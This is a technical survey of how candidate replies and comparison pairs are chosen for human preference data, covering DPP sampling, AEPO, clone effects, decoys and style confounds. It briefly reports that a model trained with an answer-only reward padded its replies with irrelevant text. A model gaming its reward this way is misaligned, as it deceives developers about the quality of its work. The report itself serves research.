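On general instructions, DQO raised the average reward of a single reply from 5.65 to 5.92, and of the best of ten replies from 8.39 to 8.74. On school mathematics, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten rose from 87.9% to 91.2%, while single-answer accuracy fell from 76.8% to 76.3%. Most of the diversity measures counted words and phrases, so they don't show whether the replies expressed a wider range of values.

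When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained the model on mathematics with a reward that checked only the final answer, it learned to give the correct answer and then add irrelevant text, which made its replies look different from one another. They switched to a reward model that scored the whole reply. A developer using DQO to fill candidate pools would have to watch for similar padding, because readers might choose between replies based on it.

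### Estimating averages

Like evenly spaced draws, some DPPs give more precise averages than independent points. Rémi Bardenet and Adrien Hardy proved this in *Monte Carlo with Determinantal Point Processes* (2020). They constructed DPPs for points in a d-dimensional cube and used them to estimate the average of a smooth function. With N points, the typical error shrinks in proportion to

N^(−1/2 − 1/(2d))

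whereas with independent points it shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2). In one dimension, using 100 times as many points makes the error 100 times smaller instead of 10 times. The advantage fades as the number of dimensions grows:

| Dimensions | Reduction in error from 100 times as many points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times |
| 2 | 32 times |
| 10 | 12.6 times |
| 384 | 10.06 times |
| Independent points, any number of dimensions | 10 times |

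The reason is that the space to cover grows quickly with dimension. A hundred points can form a 10-by-10 grid in two dimensions, but a ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners, too many for 100 points to cover. Repulsion helps little when points are already far apart. Small text embeddings often have 384 dimensions, so this result guarantees almost no improvement in averages over replies. A kernel with two or three value ratings would be more promising if readers' rewards vary smoothly with those ratings.

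A k-DPP also changes how often each reply appears, and a developer has to correct for this. In the three-reply pool with equal quality, suppose a reader gives the religious reply a reward of 1 and the secular ones 0. The pool's average is 0.33, but because the religious reply appears in 91% of pairs, a simple average over the chosen pairs gives about 0.46. Dividing each rating by that reply's chance of inclusion, which the developer can calculate from the kernel, removes the bias. This correction is impossible with greedy selection, because most of the pool has no chance of being chosen.

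### Comparisons that repel one another

A DPP can also choose which comparisons to ask about, with comparisons as its items instead of replies. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) developed this approach for robots, building on a 2019 preprint. A person watches two robot movements and picks the better one, and the software estimates how much the person cares about features such as speed or distance from an obstacle.

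Choosing each comparison based on all the earlier answers is slow and prevents several people from answering at once. The alternative is to choose a batch of ten comparisons together. If the software took the ten most informative, many would be nearly identical, and their answers would provide the same information.

Biyik and colleagues describe each comparison by the difference between the two movements' features. Two comparisons are similar if these differences are close, using the same exponential formula as the kernel for value ratings. A comparison's quality is its mutual information, or how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences. The software starts with 500,000 random comparisons, keeps the 200 most informative, and greedily picks ten with a large determinant. After the person answers all ten, the software updates its estimates and builds the next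 batch.

They tested this with simulated users who never made mistakes, on five tasks that included driving a car and moving a robot arm. For each task they tried 100 random sets of preferences, with 60 or 90 comparisons each. The DPP learned the preferences best on four tasks. On the fifth, landing a spacecraft, it did worse than a simpler rule that repeatedly finds the two most similar comparisons and drops the less informative one. All the batch methods took about three to four seconds per comparison, while choosing one at a time took between 36 and 146 seconds. Part of that gap arose because the slower method also had to design each movement from scratch.

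Biyik and colleagues also ran a study with ten people, but they used the simpler rule, so the evidence for the DPP comes from simulation. Ordinary readers are less consistent than these simulated users, and a reply has far more features than the few in each robot task.

With language models, a developer could use both kinds of repulsion. A DPP over replies would make the candidates in each set differ, while a DPP over comparisons would keep the sets in a batch from all differing in the same way. For example, if several sets contrasted religious and secular comfort, the next might contrast advice to rest with advice to keep busy.

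The similarity formula would need to square the cosine of the angle between two feature differences, so that opposite directions count as identical. Subtracting a secular reply's features from a religious reply's gives the opposite of subtracting in the other order. Without the square, the formula gives these two differences a low similarity, although both comparisons provide the same information about religious content.

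## Selecting a few responses to label by distance and quality

A language model can write 128 replies to a prompt using only computing time, but people have to judge them. If we assume for illustration that each reply takes one minute to judge, 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts would take about 2,100 hours. At the $28 to $90 an hour that Zhang, Milli and colleagues paid their annotators, that would cost about $60,000 to $192,000, compared with about $900 to $3,000 for judging only two replies per prompt.

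Jinnai and Honda (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts*, introduce Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization (AEPO), which automatically chooses two replies to judge. It picks two that are typical of the pool but unlike each other. Determinant-based selection also trades quality against diversity, but AEPO uses a simpler formula and treats typicality as a sign of a useful reply.

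### Typical but different

Let u(x, y) be the similarity of two replies' embeddings. In a pool of N replies, the typicality of reply x is

t(x) = (sum of u(x, y) over all other replies y) / N

AEPO picks the pair with the highest value of

t(x) + t(y) − λ × u(x, y)

where λ sets how much similarity within the pair counts against it. For a set of k replies, the penalty is 2λ/k times the sum of the similarities of all the pairs in the set.

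Suppose a pool holds five replies about grief. A and B both say that time heals, C suggests talking to friends, D suggests keeping busy, and R suggests prayer. The similarities between the replies are invented for this example.

| | A | B | C | D | R | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.9 | – | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | – | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
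| D | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | – | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.40 |

The next table gives the scores of five pairs. Each of the other five has the same score as one of these, because A and B are interchangeable, as are C and D.

| Pair | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | **1.12** | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| A and C | 1.08 | **0.73** | 0.38 |
| C and D | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
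| A and R | 0.96 | 0.71 | **0.46** |
| C and R | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

With no penalty, AEPO picks the near-duplicates. With a λ of 0.5, it picks two different kinds of secular advice. It includes the religious reply only with a λ of 1.

Jinnai and Honda's examples show the same progression. With λ at 0, AEPO selected two identical replies to a request to paraphrase a sentence about cold weather. For a prompt about whether it was wrong to serve an important customer a drink in a used cup, both selected replies condemned it when λ was 0.5. When λ was 1, one called it a moral error and the other a matter of business etiquette.

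A pool of 128 replies contains 8,128 pairs, few enough for software to score them all. For sets of four, of which there are about 10.7 million, Jinnai and Honda suggest adding replies one at a time instead of scoring every set.

### Tests with equal label budgets

The main alternative is best-and-worst-of-N labelling, also known as West-of-N. Annotators judge all N replies to a prompt, and the developer trains on the best and the worst. This gives a clear contrast but uses up the budget quickly. If the budget allows an average of two judgments per prompt, judging four replies to each prompt covers only half of the prompts, and judging 128 covers one in 64.

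Jinnai and Honda compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They generated up to 128 replies per prompt with Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters. A reward model labeled the replies in place of human annotators, and the researchers trained Mistral on the resulting pairs with DPO. The table shows how often a second reward model, Eurus, scored the trained model's replies higher than the original's, averaged over three runs.

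| Selection method | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| Best and worst of 4, half the prompts | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Best and worst of 8, a quarter of the prompts | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| Best and worst of 128, 1/64 of the prompts | 52.9% | – | – |
| AEPO, λ = 0 | 55.3% | – | – |
| AEPO, λ = 0.5 | 60.3% | 68.0% | 80.1% |
| AEPO, λ = 1 | 60.3% | 62.1% | 71.6% |
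| AEPO, λ = 2 | 59.8% | 63.8% | 77.7% |
| Best and worst of 128, all prompts (64 times the labels) | 67.3% | 65.3% | 72.5% |

On AlpacaFarm, choosing responses by typicality alone did worse than choosing at random, and adding the penalty for similarity raised the win rate by about five points. Using all the labels on a few prompts did worst.

In the first version of Jinnai and Honda (2024), *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, labelling more replies per prompt with best-and-worst-of-8 worked better on the helpfulness data than using a λ of 1, the only value tested there. Jinnai and Honda suggested that a model might learn helpfulness from a few very good examples but need a wider range to learn harmlessness. The published version added λ values of 0.5 and 2, and both beat best-and-worst-of-8.

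Oddly, the λ values above and below 1 both did better than 1 on both Anthropic datasets. The figures for a λ of 1, random pairs, and best-and-worst labelling of 4 and 8 replies are the same in both versions of the paper, so the researchers may have run the other two λ values later. If anything else had changed by then, that could partly explain why those two values did better.

The size of the gain also depends on which reward model scores the responses. On harmlessness, AEPO with a λ of 0.5 led random pairs by 12 points when scored with Eurus but by only 2 when scored with another reward model, PairRM. In a single AlpacaFarm run that trained more of Mistral's parameters, best-and-worst-of-4 scored about as well as AEPO with Eurus.

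AEPO beat best-and-worst-of-128, which used 64 times as many labels, on the two Anthropic datasets. Jinnai and Honda suspect that the extremes of 128 replies include broken text that the labelling reward model scored too highly. Human annotators might not make that mistake, so the result may not hold with human labels.

AEPO did about as well when it used BLEU, which measures word overlap, instead of embeddings. Its gains therefore don't depend on detecting differences in meaning, and they are weak evidence that the selected pairs differ in values.

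AEPO also beat random pairs and best-and-worst labelling on a test of Japanese judgments of right and wrong, which came closer to measuring values. But each question had a single correct answer based on human annotations, so the test couldn't show whether AEPO preserves a minority's view.

### How typicality excludes a minority

The first version of the paper called typicality "quality", and the published version calls it "representativeness". The earlier name comes from minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method that generates many outputs and returns the one most similar to the rest. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that an output that disagrees with the others is risky because it could be much better or much worse than the consensus. The method works well in translation, where good answers tend to resemble one another.

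Replies about grief can be good in different ways. Suppose that a share q of the pool is religious, that two replies of the same kind have a similarity of a, and that two of different kinds have a lower similarity of b. Replacing one reply in a secular pair with a religious one reduces the pair's typicality by (1 − 2q)(a − b) and its penalty by λ(a − b). AEPO therefore prefers the mixed pair only if

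λ > 1 − 2q

The actual similarities cancel out. If 5% of the pool is religious, λ must be above 0.9 for AEPO to include a religious reply. With a λ of 0.5, AEPO would leave out any stance held by less than a quarter of the pool. In sets of four, the threshold for a 5% stance falls to 0.6 because the religious reply differs from three others.

Raising λ isn't a reliable fix, because real pools also contain replies that are unusual in ways that don't matter. Suppose a pool of 100 holds 94 ordinary secular replies, five religious ones, and one secular reply in verse. Any two ordinary secular replies have a similarity of 0.8, as do any two religious ones. An ordinary secular reply and a religious one have a similarity of 0.75, and the verse reply has a similarity of 0.6 to every other reply.

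| λ | Pair that AEPO picks |
|---|---|
| Below 0.89 | Two ordinary secular replies |
| 0.89 to 0.99 | One ordinary secular, one religious |
| Above 0.99 | One ordinary secular, one in verse |

None of the values that Jinnai and Honda tested falls in the middle range. With any of them, AEPO would never show a reader a religious reply from this pool, even though it is meant to diversify the candidates. Two replies drawn at random would include a religious one about 10% of the time.

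Selecting purely by distance has a similar problem. Coreset selection, which Jinnai and Honda also tested, picks replies so that no reply in the pool is far from all of the selected ones. It would always pick the religious reply from the pool of five, but from the pool of 100 it would always pick the verse. The other reply in that second pair could then equally well be an ordinary secular one or a religious one. On AlpacaFarm, coreset selection did about as well as random pairs, at 57.7%.

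Typicality can also favour compromises. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service model told to write either troubleshooting steps or an email requesting a replacement. The reply most similar to the others mixed the two, which the instructions ruled out. Similarly, a reply offering both prayer and practical advice resembles both kinds of comfort, so it could score higher than a good example of either. If AEPO picked it, a reader's choice would reveal less about which kind they wanted.

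Eikema and colleagues studied 3,000 pools with 350,000 replies in total. Each pool contained distinct groups, such as replies expressing different emotions or replies written as a list, a paragraph or a table. The most typical reply in the pool was also the most typical in its own group in only 36% of cases with one similarity measure and 48% with another.

Eikema and colleagues found that giving more weight to replies of the same kind when measuring typicality improved the final output on two tests of instruction-following. The same change might help AEPO, because a religious reply compared only with other religious replies would be as typical as a secular reply compared with other secular ones. However, the software would first have to recognise the religious replies as a group, which is also the weak point of clustering a pool.

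### Looking for a wide gap in quality

Another way to save labels is to predict which replies annotators would rate best and worst, then ask about only those two. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this with replies from 30 open-weight models to each prompt. The software estimates each reply's reward and how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after each batch of labels.

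They proposed two selection rules. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in reward, given the uncertainty in the estimates. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws plausible rewards at random from the estimates and picks one reply with a high draw and one with a low draw. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to a model's average score on four tests after DPO, and to a separately trained reward model's score.

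| Selection method | Replies judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |

Both rules did about as well as best-and-worst-of-30 while using a fifteenth as many judgments. Models trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of the selected pairs beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs. However, the judge was a language model, and the rules reduce only the number of labels needed, since the developer still has to generate all 30 replies.

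A wide gap in quality between two replies makes a mistaken label less likely. Very predictable choices give little information about how strongly a reader prefers one reply, but the aim here is only to learn which is better.

This approach suits differences in quality better than differences in values. If half of readers want religious comfort and half want secular comfort, the two kinds have the same average reward. Once the estimates became precise, a rule that selects for wide gaps would stop pairing a good religious reply with a good secular one. It would keep pairing good replies with bad ones, which almost everyone ranks the same way.

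### Selecting pairs for other purposes

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) makes the trained model's own output more varied, and DOG-DPO reduces the amount of training. Although their names sound similar to AEPO's goals, neither method reduces the number of labels needed.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts by scoring every reply in the pool with a reward model. It puts the replies with scores near the top in one group and those with scores near the bottom in another. It then treats the rarest reply in the high-scoring group as preferred and the most common reply in the low-scoring group as rejected. Rarity can be measured by a reply's probability under the model, by how unusual its words are, or by using another language model as a judge. A setting ρ controls how wide the two groups are. At 0% the method is the same as best-and-worst-of-N,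 and at 50% every reply belongs to one of the groups.

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) trained Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The original model used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Across the three attributes, its number of distinct values was 24% of its number of valid replies. Ordinary DPO, with new replies generated during training, reduced this to 9%, while DivPO raised it to 54%. When asked for five keywords for a story, a model trained with DivPO used 75% more distinct words than one trained with DPO, but its reward was 6% lower.

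In the running example, DivPO would tend to treat a good religious reply as preferred and a poor secular one as rejected. Training on many such pairs could make religious replies more common and so improve the next candidate pool. But DivPO would have picked the religious reply because it was rare, without any reader having chosen it. The reward model might also score religious replies too low for them to enter the good group.

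*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs that already have labels, and selects 30,000 of 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets. It represents each pair by the preferred reply's embedding minus the rejected reply's, and uses a determinant to favour pairs whose differences point in new directions. For example, if many pairs contrast a refusal with instructions for making a weapon, another such pair adds little.

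With Llama 3.2 3B, a model trained on the selected pairs resisted 96.6% of attempts to make it misbehave, averaged over four tests. Training on all the pairs gave 97.7%, and training on 30,000 random pairs gave 81.1%. The model trained on the selected pairs scored lower on truthfulness than the one trained on all the pairs. Selecting the pairs and training on them was more than six times as fast as training on all the pairs.

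A version of DOG-DPO might also reduce the number of labels needed. The method squares the differences between embeddings along each of its main directions, so most of the calculation is the same whichever reply won. A developer could therefore try it for choosing pairs before anyone judges them, though Zhang, Nian and colleagues tested it only on labelled safety data. To learn about values, the developer would also need to change the weight that reduces the influence of pairs atypical of their dataset. That weight filters out noise, but it could also filter out the few pairs that contrast religious and secular comfort.

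## When the set creates the contrast it measures

Suppose 60% of readers prefer secular comfort and 40% prefer religious comfort. If a set holds three near-identical secular replies and one religious reply, the readers who prefer secular comfort split evenly among the three. Each secular reply gets 20%, and the religious reply wins with 40%. With one reply of each kind, the secular reply would win by 60% to 40%.

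Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, showed that this clone effect can mislead a reward model, not just a simple count of wins. Under the k-way choice formula, if the religious reply is chosen 40% of the time and a secular one 20%, the religious reply has 2-to-1 odds of winning when the two are paired. A reward model fitted to these choices would therefore predict that the religious reply wins 67% of such pairs, when it actually wins 40%.

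### Why clones mislead a reward model

The formula assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen doesn't depend on what else is in the set. Xu and colleagues use guesses at someone's favourite pet to illustrate the problem with this assumption. If people are evenly split between "dog" and "cat", the formula predicts that adding "feline" cuts the share for "dog" from a half to a third, even though dog lovers have no reason to switch to a synonym for "cat".

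One test used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and it chose its own answers about 70% of the time, regardless of how many were in the set. A reward model trained on pairs agreed with these choices on about 70% of new pairs. One trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers agreed on fewer than half. No people took part, but the arithmetic would be the same for human annotators with stable preferences.

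Independent sampling routinely produces clones. Xu and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks the less popular of two kinds of reply higher if the share of people who prefer the more popular kind is lower than that kind's average share of the replies in mixed sets. In the running example, secular replies make up on average 73% of each mixed set of four, so the reward model would rank religious comfort higher unless at least 73% of readers preferred secular comfort. Independent sampling therefore leaves religious comfort out of most sets and makes it look more popular than it is in the rest.

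Xu and colleagues suggest that turning each choice into several pairs might help, but it doesn't in this example. A reader who picks the religious reply produces three pairs in which religious beats secular, while a reader who picks a secular reply produces only one pair in which secular beats religious. A hundred readers produce 120 religious wins and 60 secular wins, so the religious reply again wins 67% of these pairs. Full rankings help because the secular readers rank all three secular replies above the religious one. Showing two replies of each kind also helps.

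Selection rules that avoid near-duplicates reduce the problem only if they also balance the stances. Three quite different secular replies, about friends, rest and work, would still split the secular readers among them.

Clones can also mislead when readers see only pairs. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, showed that if every pair is compared equally often, the standard fit ranks replies by their average win rate. Suppose the replies win against each other as follows:

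| | Against secular | Against religious | Against practical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | – | 60% | 55% |
| Religious | 40% | – | 70% |

Secular comfort leads with an average of 57.5%, against 55% for religious comfort. If the developer adds a second, near-identical piece of practical advice, secular comfort falls to 56.7% and religious comfort takes the lead with 60%. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), adding a third option similarly made an RLHF-trained model switch from the majority's favourite to the other original option.

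Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives less weight to replies that resemble others in the data. They proved that near-duplicates then can't change the rewards much. In a test with language models as annotators, near-duplicates affected the standard method much more than theirs. But the remedy needs a measure of similarity, and ordinary embeddings may not separate religious replies from secular ones.

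### Decoys and compromises

Adding an option can also make an existing one more popular. The attraction effect occurs when the new option is clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other. For example, if a developer adds a clumsy religious reply to a pair of good replies, one religious and one secular, few readers will pick the clumsy reply, but it may make the good religious one look better.

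*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* explains that this effect breaks a weaker rule than IIA, called regularity, under which adding an option can never raise another option's chance of being chosen. Clones don't break this rule, because they only take choices away from other options. The k-way formula obeys it too, so no set of fixed rewards can reproduce an attraction effect.

The compromise effect is the tendency to favour an option that falls between two others. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment in which people chose between cameras. When offered a cheap, basic camera and a mid-range one, they split about evenly. When a third, expensive camera was available, about half chose the mid-range one and a quarter chose each of the others.

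Sets built for variety are likely to make some responses look like compromises because they tend to include extremes. Suppose a set contains a secular reply, a reply that mentions prayer in passing, and a sermon. Some readers may choose the reply that mentions prayer because it seems moderate beside the sermon, though they would have chosen the secular reply if the sermon had been left out. The developer would then overestimate how much readers like mild religious content.

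In an experiment with gambles, *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* found both the attraction effect and a weaker compromise effect. Participants picked the clearly worse options in only 2% of the trials designed to test attraction, yet those options still shifted their choices among the others. So a developer can't assume that a reply nobody picks is harmless. The strength of these effects for AI replies is uncertain, because written replies differ from one another in many more ways than cameras or gambles do.

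In telephone surveys, 11 to 49% of respondents would choose a middle answer if offered one but wouldn't volunteer it, according to *Effect of Branching Middle Responses in Dichotomous Polar Scales in Web Surveys* (Suzer Gurtekin, 2022). Some may hold moderate views, while others may want to avoid taking sides.

In an experiment in a 1992 European survey, O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic found that offering a middle option reduced random error without affecting the validity of the answers (*Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*). Researchers still disagree about whether to offer one. The survey in *Support for authoritarianism and use of force* left midpoints out because they let respondents settle for the first tolerable answer, especially on uncomfortable topics.

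A reply that offers both prayer and practical advice raises the same problem. A reader might choose it because they want both or because they would rather not decide. Including it in only half of the sets would let the developer see which other replies readers choose less often when it is present.

### Style in place of substance

Readers may also choose a reply for its style when the developer thinks they are choosing it for the value it expresses. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* how strongly style can reveal where a reply came from. They studied a shortcut for building training data, which always treats a larger model's reply as preferred and a smaller model's as rejected.

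They tested whether a simple classifier could separate preferred replies to school mathematics problems from rejected ones using only 11 style features, such as bold text and hash signs. Length was excluded. The classifier ranked a random preferred reply above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another. Guessing would give 50%.

Model size determined these labels, so they don't show that people choose by style. But a similar problem can arise if a developer uses one model or instruction for religious replies and another for secular ones. For a feature that is either present or absent, Curci and colleagues give the accuracy of guessing a reply's source from that feature alone as

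accuracy = 1/2 + |p − q| / 2

where p and q are the shares of replies from each source that have the feature. If 60% of the secular replies use bullet points and 10% of the religious ones do, bullet points alone identify which reply in a pair is religious 75% of the time. Readers who dislike bullet points would then appear to prefer religion.

Such patterns can also cancel out across a dataset. Suppose that religious replies use bullet points 40 percentage points more often than secular ones in answers about grief, and 40 points less often in career advice. Across the two topics combined, bullet points would not predict which reply is religious, but within each topic they would predict it 70% of the time. A reward model can learn a different shortcut for each topic.

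The style differences probably affected training. When Curci and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model with DPO on the original dataset, which used many models and a language model as judge, the model's average score on four tests rose by 4.8 points. Training on data from fixed pairs of models lowered the average by 0.14 points. Drawing replies from nine models without a judge gave better results than fixed pairs for three of the four models tested, but the results were still well below those from the judged data. The researchers didn't change the style features directly, so this is indirect evidence that style caused the problem.

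Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed a measure of how much of the difference between two replies is useful:

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + d + 1)

Here r is the preferred reply's reward minus the rejected one's, σ is the logistic function, e is the number of token edits needed to turn one reply into the other, and d is the difference between their log probabilities under the model before training. If two pairs both have r = 1, but the first has e = 100 and d = 20 and the second has e = 400 and d = 100, the first scores about four times as high.

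Across datasets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with how much training improved a model's win rate on a chat test. This was stronger than the correlation for any of its three parts. The table shows the length-adjusted win rates of Llama 3.2 1B against an older GPT-4 model.

| Training pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 14.2% |
| Both replies from Llama, labelled by a reward model | 22.8% |
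| One from Gemma and one from Mistral, labelled by a reward model | 20.0% |
| The same Gemma and Mistral pairs, with Gemma's reply always preferred | 10.3% |

The last two rows use the same replies, so the difference between them comes from the labels. When Gemma always won, the preferred replies consistently had more emojis, and the trained model learned habits like this.

Huang and Goyal's results favour taking both replies from one model, while those of Curci and colleagues favour drawing on many. Both approaches keep a reply's source from predicting whether it wins.

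DCRM would need changes to be suitable for choosing value contrasts. Good religious and secular replies differ greatly in wording, and if readers are evenly divided, a reward model might give both the same score. The pair would then have a DCRM of zero, even though it is the comparison the developer needs. Replacing the reward difference with a difference in value ratings might solve this, but that would need testing.

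### Replies that lose for being unusual

A reply that takes a rare stance may be at a disadvantage even if it is as well written as the others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed Verbalized Sampling, argue that people prefer familiar and predictable text. They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for each reply's correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the more typical reply was rated more helpful.

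They modelled the reward as

r = true quality + α × (log-probability of the reply)

The log-probability came from a base model and was averaged over the reply's tokens. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. With these weights, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a reply whose average log-probability is lower by 1 would lose about 64 to 66% of comparisons with an equally correct one.

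These estimates may partly reflect quality, because one of two equally correct replies can be clearer, and clearer text may also be more predictable. The pairs also weren't chosen to contrast values, so it is unknown how large the disadvantage is for a religious reply.

Typicality could also explain some of the default reply's popularity in the survey of 15,000 people. A developer could test this by writing religious and secular replies in both conventional and unconventional styles. If the unconventional replies lose about equally often whatever their stance, readers are probably reacting to the unfamiliar writing.

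### Caricatures and hedges

A model told to represent a group may write what outsiders imagine the group believes. For example, it may write a sermon where a member of the group might only mention prayer in passing. One model called itself a critical thinker after prompt steering, which is one sign of such exaggeration, but it is still unclear how often this happens in candidate sets.

Models can also make viewpoints too similar. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three models for replies that agreed, disagreed or took a balanced position on questions contested in Malaysia. On sensitive questions, the replies sometimes drifted towards safe, hedged positions. If a reply meant to express a religious view only says that some people find faith helpful, a religious reader has little reason to choose it.

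People who hold a view are the best judges of whether a reply expresses it fairly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used such judgments to measure coverage, and a developer could use them to screen replies before collecting preferences. The developer could also show devout readers some religious replies that the model wrote without being asked for a religious view, alongside others that it was told to write from one. If the readers consistently reject the replies the model was told to write, the instruction is probably distorting the stance.

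### Acceptable answers that become rivals

Forced choice produces a winner even when a reader likes several replies. Chua and colleagues instead asked people to judge whether each reply was acceptable on its own. For example, a reader could accept both a reply that dates Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and one that gives 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

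The study, published in June 2026, had 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts. Three people judged the three replies to each prompt. For 79% of prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. Participants accepted more than one reply 70% of the time and all three 26% of the time.

The 79% figure shows that participants were generally willing to accept several replies, but not that they agreed on which ones. They accepted 65% of all replies, and if each judgment had been an independent random draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted replies.

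Chua and colleagues also compared the number of prompts on which each reply position came first with the number on which it had majority support:

| Reply position | Came first | Accepted by a majority |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 |
| B | 36 | 80 |
| C | 14 | 73 |

All three positions had similar support, but position A looks dominant if only first places count. Much of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, since 44 of the 107 prompts had no single most accepted reply.

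The sample was small, and nobody in the study had to pick just one reply, so it can't show what forced choice would have done. Someone who accepts two replies may also still prefer one of them. But the study does support the concern that forced choice can make indifference look like disagreement. Suppose that 30% of readers prefer religious comfort, 20% prefer secular comfort and 50% like both equally. If the last group picks at random, the result is about 55% to 45%, and the developer would see a closely divided population even though half of it has no preference.

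Some readers may have no stable opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared scores that the same person in the PRISM dataset had given to nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two replies may be easier than scoring one, but they expect unstable answers to be more common on questions about values.

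### Independent sets frame the choice too

None of this makes independent sampling neutral, since a religious reply can't win when every reply in the set is secular. Sets that do include a religious reply usually contain three secular ones, which brings back the clone effect. An advantage of independent sampling is that it shows what the current model would ordinarily offer.

Annotators can complain about a preachy response, but they may never think of a viewpoint that the set leaves out. Pollsters have the same problem with closed questions. Pew Research Center notes that researchers sometimes run a pilot with open questions to find the most common answers.

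A developer can also ask open questions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses answers from PRISM's survey, in which people described in their own words how an AI should behave. They could mention preferences that no candidate reply had suggested. But their answers averaged only 40 words and probably reflect what came to mind first, so open questions can reveal missing options but not provide a complete list.

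### Checks for artificial contrasts

If the developer has a large pool, they can choose religious and secular replies of similar length that readers rate as equally well written. Huang and Goyal tested a related approach by selecting the pairs with the highest DCRM from existing pools, and the trained models did better on general chat tests. They didn't test whether this helps a developer learn values. Matching length isn't enough by itself, because Curci and colleagues could separate pairs of models by style, including one pair with almost no difference in length.

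**Developers could write each stance in several styles.** For example, they could write a religious and a secular reply, each as a plain paragraph and as bullet points, then show readers all four. If readers favour the religious reply in both formats, the format can't explain their choice. A second model should check that rewriting hasn't changed the advice. No study covered here has tried this with value contrasts, but Ghafouri and colleagues checked how rewording harmful prompts affects their ratings. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

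**A developer can test whether style predicts stance or choice.** This check takes the least work, because part of it can be done before anyone labels the replies. The developer trains a simple classifier to guess each reply's stance from features such as length, headings and bullet points, then tests it on new prompts. If it does much better than chance on any topic, the set needs rebuilding. After labelling, the developer can repeat the test to see whether the same features predict people's choices. If they do, the result is harder to interpret, because readers may really prefer a style. Curci and colleagues showed that such a classifier can detect style differences, but only with labels based on model size.

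**Each comparison should include the default reply and a "no preference" option.** Including the default reply lets researchers see when people prefer something else, as in Community Alignment, but it should follow the same length instructions as the other replies.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested a five-point scale on which people could say that one reply was much better, slightly better or about the same. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same reply in 68% of them. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" judgments to test their models.

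Some people might choose "no preference" to save effort. Asking them which way they lean can help. Wang and Krosnick found that this follow-up slightly improved data quality for survey questions with a middle option. The developer should store the two answers separately, because a lean reported only when pressed is weaker evidence than a clear choice.

If only forced choices are available, researchers can try to infer how strong the preferences are. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) replaced DPO's fixed sensitivity to reward differences with a range of sensitivities learned from the data. This reduced the influence of ambiguous choices and improved overall performance by 11.2 points for one small model. But the method assumes that people differ in how strongly they react, so it can't show that a particular reader had no preference.

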